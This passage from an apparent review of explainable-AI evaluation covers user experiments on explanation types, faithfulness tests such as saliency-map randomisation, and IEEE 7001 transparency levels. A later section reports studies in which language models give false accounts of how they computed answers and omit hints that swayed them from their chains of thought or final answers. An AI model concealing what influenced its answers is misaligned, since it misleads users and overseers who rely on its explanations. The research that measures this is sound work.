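The raters in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* put this work at Level 1 and called the models post-hoc. But the weights were the model itself, and anyone could use them to calculate its prediction for any apartment. The weights are therefore a complete decision rule, so Level 4 fits the groups that saw them at least as well as Level 1.

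The other groups were not at the null level either. In the first two experiments, everyone who had a model practised on ten apartments and saw its prediction and the actual price each time. This showed them where the model came close and where it missed, which is the kind of information found at Levels 2 and 3. The comparison is therefore roughly between examples alone and examples with a rule.

In the main part of the first experiment, participants saw twelve new apartments. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. About a fifth of the 1,250 participants had no model and only estimated prices.

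| Outcome | How the researchers measured it | Result in the first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Distance between the model's prediction and the participant's guess at it | Best with two features and visible weights |
| Following the model on ordinary apartments | Distance between the model's prediction and the participant's own estimate | No significant difference between two visible weights and eight hidden ones |
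| Correcting a large mistake | The same distance, for an apartment that the model badly overpriced | Worse with visible weights |
| Performance on ordinary apartments | Distance between the actual price and the participant's own estimate | Little difference overall, but worst with eight visible weights |

Most surprisingly, participants who could see the model's weights stayed closer, on average, to a mistakenly high price than participants who could not. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, so its bathrooms alone added more than $1 million to the prediction. The visible weights showed exactly where the inflated price came from. The case for Level 4 is that a rule lets users think about when a decision is correct, but having the rule did not lead these users to do so.

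Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, because people busy with the weights may not have noticed how odd the apartment was. Their later experiments support this. In the second, with 750 new participants, they cut all prices to a tenth and got nearly the same results, so New York's high prices did not explain the effect. In the third, 1,000 participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model, and those with visible weights then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of visible weights nearly disappeared for participants who also saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual.

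The note contained nothing about how the model works, so a rater would have no reason to change the level. Asking for an estimate first would not change the level either.

The number of features also mattered a great deal. People who saw two weights predicted the model best, and people who saw eight predicted it worst, worse than people who saw no weights. The two-weight and eight-weight groups both had a complete rule, so their explanations were at the same level.

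The third experiment also tested whether people followed the model more when they could see how it worked. It used a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ meaningfully between people given a model with two visible weights and people given one with eight hidden weights. In the first experiment, people with two visible weights reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but the difference was not significant in the second experiment.

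The experiments could have missed a small effect. The first had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000 in how closely people followed the model, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. Participants in the first three experiments also got a flat payment of $1.50 or $2.50, so they earned nothing extra by studying the model's weights, whereas a buyer with money at stake might study them more closely.

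### Rules against examples

The pricing experiments added a rule to examples, whereas *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared rules with examples in a system that advised people on managing diabetes. Participants got advice with rules, with examples, or with no explanation. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. But both kinds of explanation persuaded people to follow advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved their decisions.

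On a plain reading, this experiment compares Level 4 with Level 2, and the result for understanding fits the order of the levels. However, both kinds of explanation were contrastive, meaning they addressed why the system gave one piece of advice instead of another. The definition of Level 6 mentions such contrasts, so a strict rater could put both kinds at Level 6, in which case the experiment would not test the order.

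Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that the explanations didn't improve decisions because both the rules and the examples dealt with one piece of advice at a time and left out the underlying reasons for it. A patient who learns that the system recommends less insulin before exercise still has to know how exercise affects blood sugar to notice when the advice is wrong. Expert-system researchers would have called the missing reasons a knowledge justification, which has no clear place on the Scorecard.

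*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports the same complaint from participants in a loan experiment, who commented on explanations that used weights, rules and changes to an applicant's details. One participant wanted to know how the system arrived at the weights. Twelve found the rules hard to understand and missed the "reasoning" behind them. Another found an explanation helpful but hard to trust without knowing the mechanisms behind the AI.

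The experiment also tested whether understanding differed between groups.

| What participants understood | Difference between groups |
|---|---|
| The loan applications | Not significant |
| The AI | p = 0.045 |
| The explanations | p = 0.019 |

These p-values are the probabilities of differences at least this large if the type of explanation had no effect. Neither is very convincing, because both are above the threshold of about 0.017 that a common correction for three tests requires. The tests also only indicate that the groups differed somewhere, so even a much smaller p-value would not show that understanding rose from weights to rules to counterfactuals.

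### Warnings about where a system fails

Telling people where a system goes wrong improves their decisions most. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked people to spot fake reviews, classify satellite images and identify birds, and gave them short descriptions of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. The descriptions could make people's decisions more accurate, both by helping them notice the AI's failures and by getting them to rely on it more where it was strong. The persuasive explanations in the diabetes study did not produce this appropriate reliance.

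Cabrera and colleagues followed three principles in writing the descriptions. Users should be able to act on a description, which includes knowing how to override the AI when it is wrong. Descriptions should also be short and easy to remember, and they should cover only common or serious failures. For the lender, a description might read "We often refuse good borrowers who have just made a large purchase". A loan officer could then ask applicants about recent purchases.

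This sentence's level is unclear. It describes a kind of failure rather than a single case, so it is not quite an instance (Level 3). Unlike the letter about the boiler (Level 5), it doesn't explain why the failures happen. Yet it lets a user anticipate failures, which Level 5 is supposed to make possible. The result suggests that information about failures helps users, but it doesn't show that diagnoses help more than examples, because nobody in the experiment got a diagnosis to compare with the descriptions.

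Two smaller studies suggest why short descriptions work. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites a study by Bansal and colleagues (2019), in which 25 participants formed better mental models when the task had fewer irrelevant features, when the AI's errors were less random, and when the boundary between its decisions was simpler. A system whose errors follow no pattern is hard to describe in one sentence, so an explanation at Level 3 or 5 is unlikely to help its users much. In a study with 60 participants, Nourani and colleagues (2019) found that meaningless explanations made it harder for people to judge how well the system performed. A bad explanation can therefore be worse than none, although the Scorecard places any explanation above the null level.

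### Counterfactuals

*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions in familiar and unfamiliar domains* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) compared the two kinds of explanation. For the refused applicant, the causal version would be "Refused, because 68 is above 63" and the counterfactual "With a burden of 63, we would have approved you". Participants saw an AI's decisions about whether people were over the alcohol limit for driving, a familiar subject, or about the safety of chemicals, an unfamiliar one.

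Participants judged the counterfactuals more helpful than the causal explanations. Counterfactuals also improved their accuracy more when they made the decisions themselves, but not when they predicted the AI's decisions. The ranking of Level 6 above a "because" sentence therefore holds for satisfaction and for people's own decisions, but not for prediction. This is an example of the gap that Buçinca and colleagues warned about, since a researcher who tested only prediction would have concluded that counterfactuals add nothing.

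The form of a counterfactual matters too. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports an experiment with four groups. Participants first saw cases with the model's prediction and, except in the control group, an explanation. They then saw cases without a prediction or an explanation, and in half of these trials the researchers also hid 30% of the features. Only interval counterfactuals significantly improved both understanding and demonstrated trust compared with the control group.

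An interval counterfactual gives a range of values instead of one. The lender could write "With any burden from 0 to 63, we would have approved you". An applicant given only a single value of 63 might think that the burden has to be exactly 63, or that 50 might be suspiciously low, and the range rules out both mistakes. In effect, the interval reveals one condition of the decision rule, which may be why it helped with new cases. If so, part of the benefit of this Level 6 explanation comes from Level 4 content.

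Even if only intervals significantly beat the control group, they may not be better than the other kinds of explanation. One explanation can beat the control group with a p-value of 0.04 and another miss significance with 0.06, although the two hardly differ. Researchers have to compare intervals with another kind of explanation directly to show that intervals are better. Greater trust is also an improvement only if the model is reliable enough to justify it.

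### General explanations and feedback

In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust in AI diagnostic systems*, Alam and Mueller (2021) had people play the part of patients with an AI doctor. The AI's first diagnosis was wrong, and the AI had to revise it before the patient got better. Explanations of particular decisions raised satisfaction during the revision, when patients had most reason to worry, but had little effect before or after it. A global explanation did not affect satisfaction at the time, but it improved people's later judgements of how well they understood the AI.

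So timing is another influence that the Scorecard leaves out. An experimenter who asked only at the end might conclude that explaining particular decisions is useless, while one who asked only during the revision would have dismissed the global explanation.

In a second experiment, Alam and Mueller found that pictures or examples combined with a written rationale increased satisfaction and trust more than the written rationale alone. The rationale is closest to Level 4, so adding pictures or examples from lower levels would not change the explanation's highest level. The result supports Mueller and colleagues' recommendation to combine levels. But the experiment measured satisfaction, trust and judged understanding, so it doesn't show that patients could predict the AI's next diagnosis.

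There is hardly any evidence on whether Level 7 explanations help users. Vasu and colleagues tested the image-retrieval system that the Scorecard's raters scored twice. Heat maps on the results improved searches modestly, and more so for cluttered pictures. But the study compared searching with heat maps to searching without them, so the improvement came from a Level 1 explanation. Nobody compared heat maps that adapt to the user's criticism with heat maps that don't.

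In a study by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), which *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* also cites, non-experts were unhappy with static explanations and preferred conversations in ordinary language. This preference does not show that they would understand more after a conversation.

Average results can also hide users whom an explanation does not help. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025) examined the mental models of 69 participants to find out who gets no help from explanations, in which situations, and why. A Level 7 system would need this kind of knowledge to decide what to change and for which users.

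### Language models in place of participants

Some researchers now test explanations on language models instead of people. In one prompt, *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) instructs a model to act as a participant with some technical knowledge. The model is given five labelled cases from census data, a new case, an AI's prediction for it, and the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, and must then decide the new case's true label. Accepting a wrong prediction counts as overreliance. In another test, each model answers 300 questions in each of three conditions.

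At that scale, researchers could compare all seven levels with many explanations at each. But a language model may not have the weaknesses that determined the results with people. In the pricing experiments, participants seem to have overlooked the extra bathrooms because they were focused on the weights. A model that can easily process eight weights might not show this effect, and its answers would then make complex rules look better for human users than they are.

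### How the results compare with the ranking

The conclusions from the older experiments mostly still hold after the newer ones. The newer experiments add evidence that the form of an explanation matters within a level, as the interval counterfactuals suggest, but they don't test the whole order of levels. The table lists the main comparisons and the levels inferred for them. A result fits the ranking if the higher-level explanation did better. Several studies only compared an explanation with none, which is the easiest test for any scale to pass.

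| Study | Levels compared | Outcome | Result | Fits the ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Rule with two visible weights (4) against examples (3) | Predicting the model | Better with the rule | Yes |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Rule with visible weights (4) against examples (3) | Correcting a large mistake | Worse with the rule | No |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Rule with eight weights (4) against rule with two (4) | Predicting the model | Worse with eight | The levels are the same |
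| Van der Waa and colleagues | Rules (4) against examples (2) | Understanding | Slight advantage for rules | Yes, unless both are at Level 6 |
| Van der Waa and colleagues | Rules (4) and examples (2) against nothing | Quality of decisions | No improvement from either | No |
| Cabrera and colleagues | Descriptions of failures (3 or 5) against nothing | Accuracy and appropriate reliance | Can improve both | Yes, but only against nothing |
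| Celar and Byrne | Counterfactuals (6) against causes (1 or 4) | Judged helpfulness | Higher for counterfactuals | Yes |
| Celar and Byrne | Counterfactuals (6) against causes (1 or 4) | Predicting the AI | No advantage | No |
| Celar and Byrne | Counterfactuals (6) against causes (1 or 4) | People's own decisions | Better with counterfactuals | Yes |
| *Improving understanding and trust in AI* | Interval counterfactuals (6) against nothing | Understanding and demonstrated trust | Better with intervals | Yes, but only against nothing |
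| Alam and Mueller | Rationale with pictures or examples (4) against rationale alone (4) | Satisfaction and trust | Better with the combination | The levels are the same |
| Vasu and colleagues | Heat maps (1) against nothing | Success in image searches | Modest improvement | Yes, but only against nothing |

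## Tests of whether explanations match the model

People in a user experiment can understand, like and act on a false explanation, usually with no way to notice that it is false. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "bird" and the heat map colours only the sky. The model may rely on the sky, or the software that drew the map may have gone wrong. A map that coloured the bird would also prove little. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that a flawed model and an unfaithful explanation can together produce a picture that looks right.

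Tests of faithfulness examine the model instead of the reader. An explanation implies something about how the model would behave if its input or inner workings changed, so researchers make the change and compare the result with what the explanation implied. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that propose or use automatic measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups, though some measures concern qualities other than faithfulness, such as brevity.

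Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why do explanations fail?* that developers should test faithfulness first. Developers can do this without users, and it helps them find the source of later problems. For example, if applicants misuse a lender's letter, the lender needs to know whether they misread it or the letter was false.

### A test for each kind of claim

The right test depends on what the explanation claims, and so roughly on its Scorecard level.

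| Explanation | Test | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Surface features (1) | Remove the features, or randomise the model and draw the map again | The output, or the map, hardly changes |
| Successes and failures (2 and 3) | Run the system on the same cases | It gives different outputs |
| Decision rule (4) | Compare the rule with the model on many cases | They disagree |
| Diagnosis of a failure (5) | Change only the alleged cause | The mistake remains |
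| Counterfactual (6) | Make the change and rerun the model | The decision stays the same |
| Explanations that adapt (7) | Repeat the test for their lower level before and after the feedback | They match the model no better |

Deleting the features an explanation lists can show whether the model uses them. For example, a spam filter might give an email a 95% chance of being spam and highlight the words "free" and "winner". If deleting them lowers the figure to 40%, while deleting other pairs of words leaves it above 90%, the filter does use the highlighted words. A drop to only 93% is harder to interpret, because the filter may have ignored both words or may rely on another word, such as "prize", once they are gone. Deletion can also produce broken sentences unlike anything in the training data, and the filter's response to these may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary emails.

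Testing a diagnosis requires a comparison too. According to the note about the forest-fire detector, mist caused a false alarm. Suppose the developers edit the mist out of 40 pictures that caused false alarms, and 30 of the alerts disappear when they rerun the detector. Any edit might affect the detector, so they should also test the effect of removing an equally large patch of hillside instead. If that cancels only three alerts, mist is the likely cause of most of the false alarms, but not all of them. The note also attributes the problem to smoke with soft edges in the training images. To test that, the developers would have to retrain the detector on different pictures of smoke and see whether it still mistakes mist for smoke.

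Researchers applied this kind of test in 2026 to Gemma, a Google language model that kept misreading the range of a simple function. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" made the mistake almost disappear, which is good evidence that the names had caused it.

A counterfactual is the easiest claim to check. If a letter tells the applicant that a burden of 63 would have led to approval, running the model once with that figure shows whether this is true. Running it again with 64 shows whether a smaller reduction would have been enough.

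However, an explanation can pass its test and still leave out most of the model's logic, as the sentence about a burden of 63 does. Finding the missing conditions requires testing many cases.

### A rule that agrees on 92% of cases

Suppose the lender replaces its three-part rule with a neural network and now states in its letters that it refuses anyone with a burden above 85. An auditor runs the network and the stated rule on the same 1,000 applications.

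| | Rule approves | Rule refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network approves | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Network refuses | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The auditor can calculate two figures from this table:

agreement = (900 + 20) / 1,000 = 92%

share of refusals reproduced = 20 / 100 = 20%

The lender could truthfully advertise that its rule matches the network 92% of the time, but approving everyone would match it 90% of the time, because the network approves 90% of applicants. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is only about 0.31 for the lender's rule. Agreement also depends on who is in the sample. With 100 approved applicants and 100 refused ones, the same rule would agree with the network on about 120 of 200 cases, or 60%.

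The 20% matters most to people who want to know why the lender refused them, because the rule doesn't explain the refusal for four out of five of them.

The auditor can also use the 80 unexplained refusals to improve the rule. Suppose 50 of these applicants, and none of the 900 approved applicants, have a risk estimate below 60. Adding that condition to the rule raises the share of refusals it reproduces from 20% to 70%, and the overall agreement from 92% to 97%. Thirty refusals remain unexplained, perhaps because the network combines features in a way that no short condition captures. The auditor should then test the longer rule on new applications, because a condition chosen to fit these 1,000 may fit others less well.

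Even perfect agreement would not prove that the network uses the burden. It might instead be responding to late payments, if all 20 people with a burden above 85 had also paid late. The auditor can test this by lowering the burden to 50 in each of the 20 applications, changing nothing else, and running the network again. If 14 refusals turn into approvals, the burden made the difference for those 14 people. The other six would still have been refused, so a letter that gives their burden as the only reason would mislead them.

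Bove and colleagues note that explanation methods rest on different assumptions, so two methods can rank the same features differently even when each is faithful to the model in its own terms. Some users respond by choosing the most popular method, but a method's popularity doesn't show whether it answers their question.

### Heat maps that survive randomisation

The Scorecard's raters gave Level 2 to a set of heat maps from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on the model. They took networks that had learned to recognise objects, clothes or handwritten digits and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. By the end, the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map of what it had learned should look very different.

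The simplest maps, which show the gradient, passed the test because they changed substantially as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights. The gradient is how much a slight change in each pixel would change the output. Maps from GradCAM, a method that works from the last convolutional layer of an image network, also passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network they randomised. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and guided backpropagation maps together, also failed.

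*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also tested explanations of networks trained on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture, such as most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

Adebayo and colleagues explain this by comparing the heat maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that draws the outlines in a picture. The detector uses no training data and no model, yet its output looks strikingly like some of the heat maps. A viewer sees the outline of a bird and assumes that the network relied on the bird.

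Some methods gave mixed results, including one that multiplies each pixel's brightness by its gradient. The invented numbers here show how such a map can seem unchanged after randomisation.

| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient, trained | Gradient, randomised | Map, trained | Map, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Digit | 0.5 | 4 | −2 | 2 | −1 |
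| Digit | 1 | −3 | 2 | −3 | 2 |

A black background stays at zero whatever the network's weights, so the digit stands out in both maps. If the software colours pixels only by the magnitude of their scores, the four example pixels even keep the same order of importance. But their signs have flipped, so a pixel that counted in favour of the answer now counts against it. Adebayo and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. When they included signs, the correlation between the old and new pixel rankings dropped to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, although people could still make out the bird in the map.

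*Evaluating machine-generated explanations* bases its score on a figure from this paper that shows a bird, a dog and a person eating corn, next to several kinds of map. The raters chose Level 2 because the network had classified all three pictures correctly. They also noted that one image in each row comes from an edge detector, which explains nothing about any model. The score correctly describes what the figure shows, but the Scorecard, unlike the 2025 scoresheet, has no veracity field in which to record that some of the maps failed the test.

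*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later argued that the test's result depends on the images used. Its experiments used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good map should highlight only the object that decides the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version. So a method whose maps don't depend on the model for ordinary photographs may still produce maps that do on another task, and developers need to test it on the task they care about.

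Passing the randomisation test is only a minimum requirement. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats it as a necessary condition for any explanation method, but a program that used the network's weights to seed a random pattern of coloured pixels would also pass, since new weights would give a new pattern. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new image classifier and concludes from the low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result shows that the maps depend on the weights, but the stronger conclusion would need a removal test or something similar.

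### Reasons learned from human players

The raters gave Level 4 to a system that comments in plain English on moves in the video game Frogger, where a frog must cross a road and a river. The comments sound like decision rules, for example that the frog moved forward because the path was clear. *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) describes where these reasons came from.

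Ehsan and colleagues asked 60 people to play a game and explain each move aloud. The game paused for ten seconds after every move while software transcribed the player's reason, and players could correct the text. This produced explanations for more than 2,000 moves. The researchers then trained a neural network to generate a similar explanation from the state of the game and the latest move. They define such a rationale as one that justifies an action as a human would, and they state that it need not reveal the agent's true decision process. They accept this loss of accuracy in return for quick explanations that non-experts can follow.

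In the main user study, 128 people watched five moves, each with three rationales: one from the system, the best human explanation the researchers could find, and a random explanation from the collection. Participants rated the system's rationales well above the random ones and below the best human ones on all four measures, including whether a rationale helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did.

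But human players made the moves in the study. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* reports that participants were told a computer agent had made them. They were therefore rating how well the system explained an agent that did not exist. According to the entry, the rationales also did not describe how the agent works, yet the score remained at Level 4.

A second study, with 65 people, compared two versions of the system. One based its sentences on a seven-by-seven window of squares around the frog, and the other on the whole board. 48 participants said the whole-board version made them more confident in the agent, and 15 chose the other. Most also preferred the whole-board version for explaining a mistake (46 to 17) and an unexpected move (45 to 18).

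This preference could reward unfaithful explanations. Ehsan and colleagues had found that an agent could learn to play well while seeing only a limited window around the frog. A whole-board explanation of that agent's move might cite a log the agent could not see. Participants would have no reason to object, because the log is on the screen and mentioning it makes the agent seem to plan ahead.

Testing these rationales on a real agent would be simple. If the rationale is that the frog moved right to avoid a car, the developers can remove the car and run the agent again. If the frog still moves right, on this board and on similar ones, the car was not the reason.

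### Language models' accounts of their own reasoning

A chatbot can produce explanations that take the form of any Scorecard level. When a user asks why it recommended refusing a loan, it can list features, cite past cases, state a rule, diagnose a mistake, offer a counterfactual, and revise all of these if the user complains. Like the Frogger system, it has learned from text in which people explain themselves.

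Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, gave a false explanation of how it adds two numbers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the model's internal computations. When the model adds 36 and 59, one group of internal features estimates the size of the sum while another works out its last digit, and together they give 95. But when the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the one, and then add the tens.

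That description is a decision rule, so it would be at Level 4. Comparing the rule with the model on thousands of sums might not show that the model uses a different method, because both methods give the right total. They would differ only where the model makes mistakes, so the researchers had to look inside the model. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of this research, also includes a maths problem in which Claude settled on the final number and then found steps that led to it. A reader could check every step of such a solution and not discover that the answer came first.

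### Hints that go unmentioned

Many newer systems are reasoning models, which write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This order makes the chain of thought look more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes how Yanda Chen and colleagues tested this assumption.

Anthropic researchers gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen a particular answer. If a model switches to the hinted answer, the hint has probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The rates were lower for potentially harmful prompts, at 20% and 29%, and fell as questions got harder, according to The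 Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*.

The post *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* mentions an important limit of the experiment, which is that the models didn't need to reason in writing to use the hint. On a task too hard to do without written reasoning, the models might have to write out more of the process they actually use.

*Lie to Me* (2026) also found unfaithful reasoning across model families, with substantial differences between them. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models still did better than other language models, mentioning such cues significantly more often.

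A more serious problem for users is that the answer may omit information that appears in the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* reports the difference between the two for three recent models.

| Model | Mentions the hint in its thinking | Mentions it in its answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These figures are rough because they come from a keyword search, but the gaps are far too large for a few missed synonyms to explain. Someone who sees only the answer gets an explanation that doesn't mention the hint, even though the model had written about it shortly before.

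In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compared what twelve open-weight reasoning models acknowledged in their thinking and in their answers. He collected 10,506 cases in which a model chose a wrong answer suggested by a hint. In 11.8% of them, neither the thinking nor the answer acknowledged the hint. Someone reading only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of the cases. The share of cases in which only the thinking mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's.

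In some of these cases, the model may have chosen the hinted wrong answer without being influenced by the hint, so the true rate of unmentioned influence may be somewhat lower than 11.8%.

How openly models mention a hint also depends on the kind of hint. In Young's cases, models were most open about hints that appealed to a professor's authority, mentioning 58.8% of them in both their thinking and their answers. Of the hints he classes as unethical, they mentioned 62.7% only in their thinking. *Lie to Me* found that hints involving social pressure produced less faithful explanations than hints involving broken rules. Both results can be true, though they seem opposed, because models could mention a professor's opinion more often in their answers and still omit it from both places more often.

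Mentioning the hint is also a low bar. A model could acknowledge the professor's opinion, add three invented reasons of its own, and pass.

Other researchers test whether the written reasoning itself affects the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences telling a model to leave out something an answer would normally include, such as Einstein, into the model's thinking. Some gave a mild reason, for example that pseudo-scientists had misused his name, and others expressed hatred of humans. As the title indicates, the insertions could change what the models wrote without the models disclosing it. So the chain of thought can be a cause of the answer even when the model's later explanation is unfaithful to it.

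*Thought Branches* (2025) describes a way to locate the effect of an influence, such as a hint in the prompt, that the model's written reasoning never mentions. The researchers stop the model after a given sentence, let it finish from there many times, and record how often it reaches each answer. If 30% of the continuations from the second sentence reach the hinted answer and 80% of those from the third do, the third sentence probably carried much of the hint's effect, even if it only seems to restate the question. If the percentage instead rises by a few points with each sentence, the hint biases the reasoning gradually rather than through any single sentence.

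### Counterfactuals that a language model gives for itself

A language model's own counterfactuals are easier to check than its reasoning, because the researcher only has to rerun the model on them. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne summarises a 2025 study that ran this check on seven models and three datasets.

In one example, a model predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135. A doctor asks what would have made the risk low. Suppose the model's prediction actually changes to low risk at 110.

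| The model's own counterfactual | Changes the prediction? | Smallest change? |
|---|---|---|
| "If it were 130" | No | No |
| "If it were 110" | Yes | Yes |
| "If it were 80" | Yes | No |

Mayne and his colleagues used tables of data small enough that they could get a model's prediction for every row. They could then look up whether a counterfactual changed the model's prediction and whether a smaller change would have been enough.

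When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, nearly all the answers changed the prediction, but the changes were often far too large, like the blood pressure of 80. When they asked for the smallest change, the models usually made changes too small to affect the prediction. Telling the models to consider several candidates and how they would respond to each made almost no difference. The best models did only slightly better than the weaker ones.

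All three sentences in the table would get Level 6, even though the first is false. A doctor who believed it might prescribe a drug to lower the patient's blood pressure slightly and expect the model to report a low risk. The third sentence is true but would suggest a much stronger treatment than a low-risk prediction requires. Celar and Byrne found that counterfactuals helped people make decisions, but that benefit matters little if the counterfactuals don't describe the system.

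### Training models to predict themselves

Mayne suggests that models explain themselves badly because nothing in their training rewards them for knowing how they behave. To test a remedy in 2026, researchers had an AI agent search a model's replies to thousands of real user prompts for surprising behaviour. The agent then isolated the cause by repeatedly editing each prompt and rerunning the model, as with Gemma and the names "max" and "min".

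The researchers used these investigations to train two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on two tasks. The first was to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change the model's own behaviour. The second was to write a full explanation with causes and supporting experiments.

Training on predictions worked better than training on full explanations. It improved both models, even at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer, which the training had not covered. With training on full explanations, only the larger model improved notably on hints. Its score for recognising when a hint had mattered rose from 0.59, not far above chance, to 0.68.

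The researchers also gave the explanations to other language models and asked them to predict what the original model would do after an edit. The explanations improved the predictions of weaker models but worsened those of stronger ones. Apparently, the stronger models could work out more from the original conversation, and the explanations misled them.

It is doubtful that the trained models used special access to their own workings. Llama-3.1-8B, a different model, learned to predict Qwen3-8B from the same data just as well as Qwen3-8B learned to predict itself. Special access should have given Qwen3-8B an advantage. An earlier experiment by other researchers found such an advantage with this pair of models, and nobody has yet explained the conflict. An accurate prediction is useful to users wherever it comes from, but if a model's account of itself is only a well-informed guess, users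 need to check it as they would a guess from any other source.

### How much a simplification can leave out

An explanation that fails one of these tests may still be useful. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* observes that a complete explanation of a complex system would have to be as complex as the system, so every explanation people can follow leaves something out. Even the phrase "neural network" is a metaphor that may mislead.

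In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue that faithfulness is useful but not necessary for a successful explanation. They define an explanation as successful if it gives people a coherent mental model, meaning one that further observations of the system don't contradict. They point out that people constantly accept explanations from each other without proof of correctness. People can revise their mental model if a contradiction turns up, so Jacovi and colleagues see explaining as a process of repeated correction.

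The rule that matches 92% of the lender's decisions shows where this argument works. The network refuses everyone in the sample whose burden is above 85, so an applicant with a burden of 90 who learns this can stop reapplying until the debt comes down. Until then, it does no harm that the rule leaves out other conditions. But the network also refuses 80 of the 980 applicants whose burden is 85 or less. If the applicant takes the rule to guarantee approval and spends a year reducing the burden to 84, there is still about an 8% chance of another refusal, assuming the applicant is typical of that group. That refusal would correct the applicant's mental model, but only after the year's work.

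How long an error can go unnoticed therefore matters as much as how large it is. Someone testing a rule with sliders discovers within seconds that it is incomplete. A doctor who follows a false counterfactual may not discover the error for months. A person who asks a chatbot how it adds may never learn that its explanation is wrong, though that mistake is harmless. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that coherence depends on how hard someone has looked for contradictions, and leave it to society or regulators to decide how much looking is enough.

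This supports Bove and colleagues' advice to measure faithfulness first, even when an explanation is meant to simplify. The lender could then keep its short rule and add that the rule accounts for only one in five refusals.

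## Checklists, standards and legal requirements in use

A lender might add that warning voluntarily, but people who buy, certify or challenge AI systems often want checkable requirements, set in advance, for what a system must explain.

### Five scales in one standard

IEEE 7001 is a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, which include robots, chatbots, medical diagnosis programs and loan recommendation systems. The engineering association IEEE published the final version, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022), in March 2022. The standard has separate scales from 0 to 5 for end users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

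The refused loan applicant does not clearly belong to any of these groups. In the standard's example of a medical diagnosis system, the end users are the clinicians, so a lender's end users would presumably be its loan officers. The end-user scale in the table follows the summary in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*. The lender's examples and the closest Scorecard levels are inferences.

| IEEE level | What end users get | What a loan officer might get | Closest Scorecard level |
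|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A bare refusal | Null |
| 1 | General information on how the system works | A manual on how the system assesses applications | None, or 4 if the manual states the rule |
| 2 | The same information in interactive form | An online guide with practice cases | As for IEEE Level 1, or 6 if officers can change the cases |
| 3 | Answers to "why?" about specific cases | "Refused, because 68 is above 63" | 4 |
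| 4 | Answers to "what if?" | The page with three sliders | 6 |
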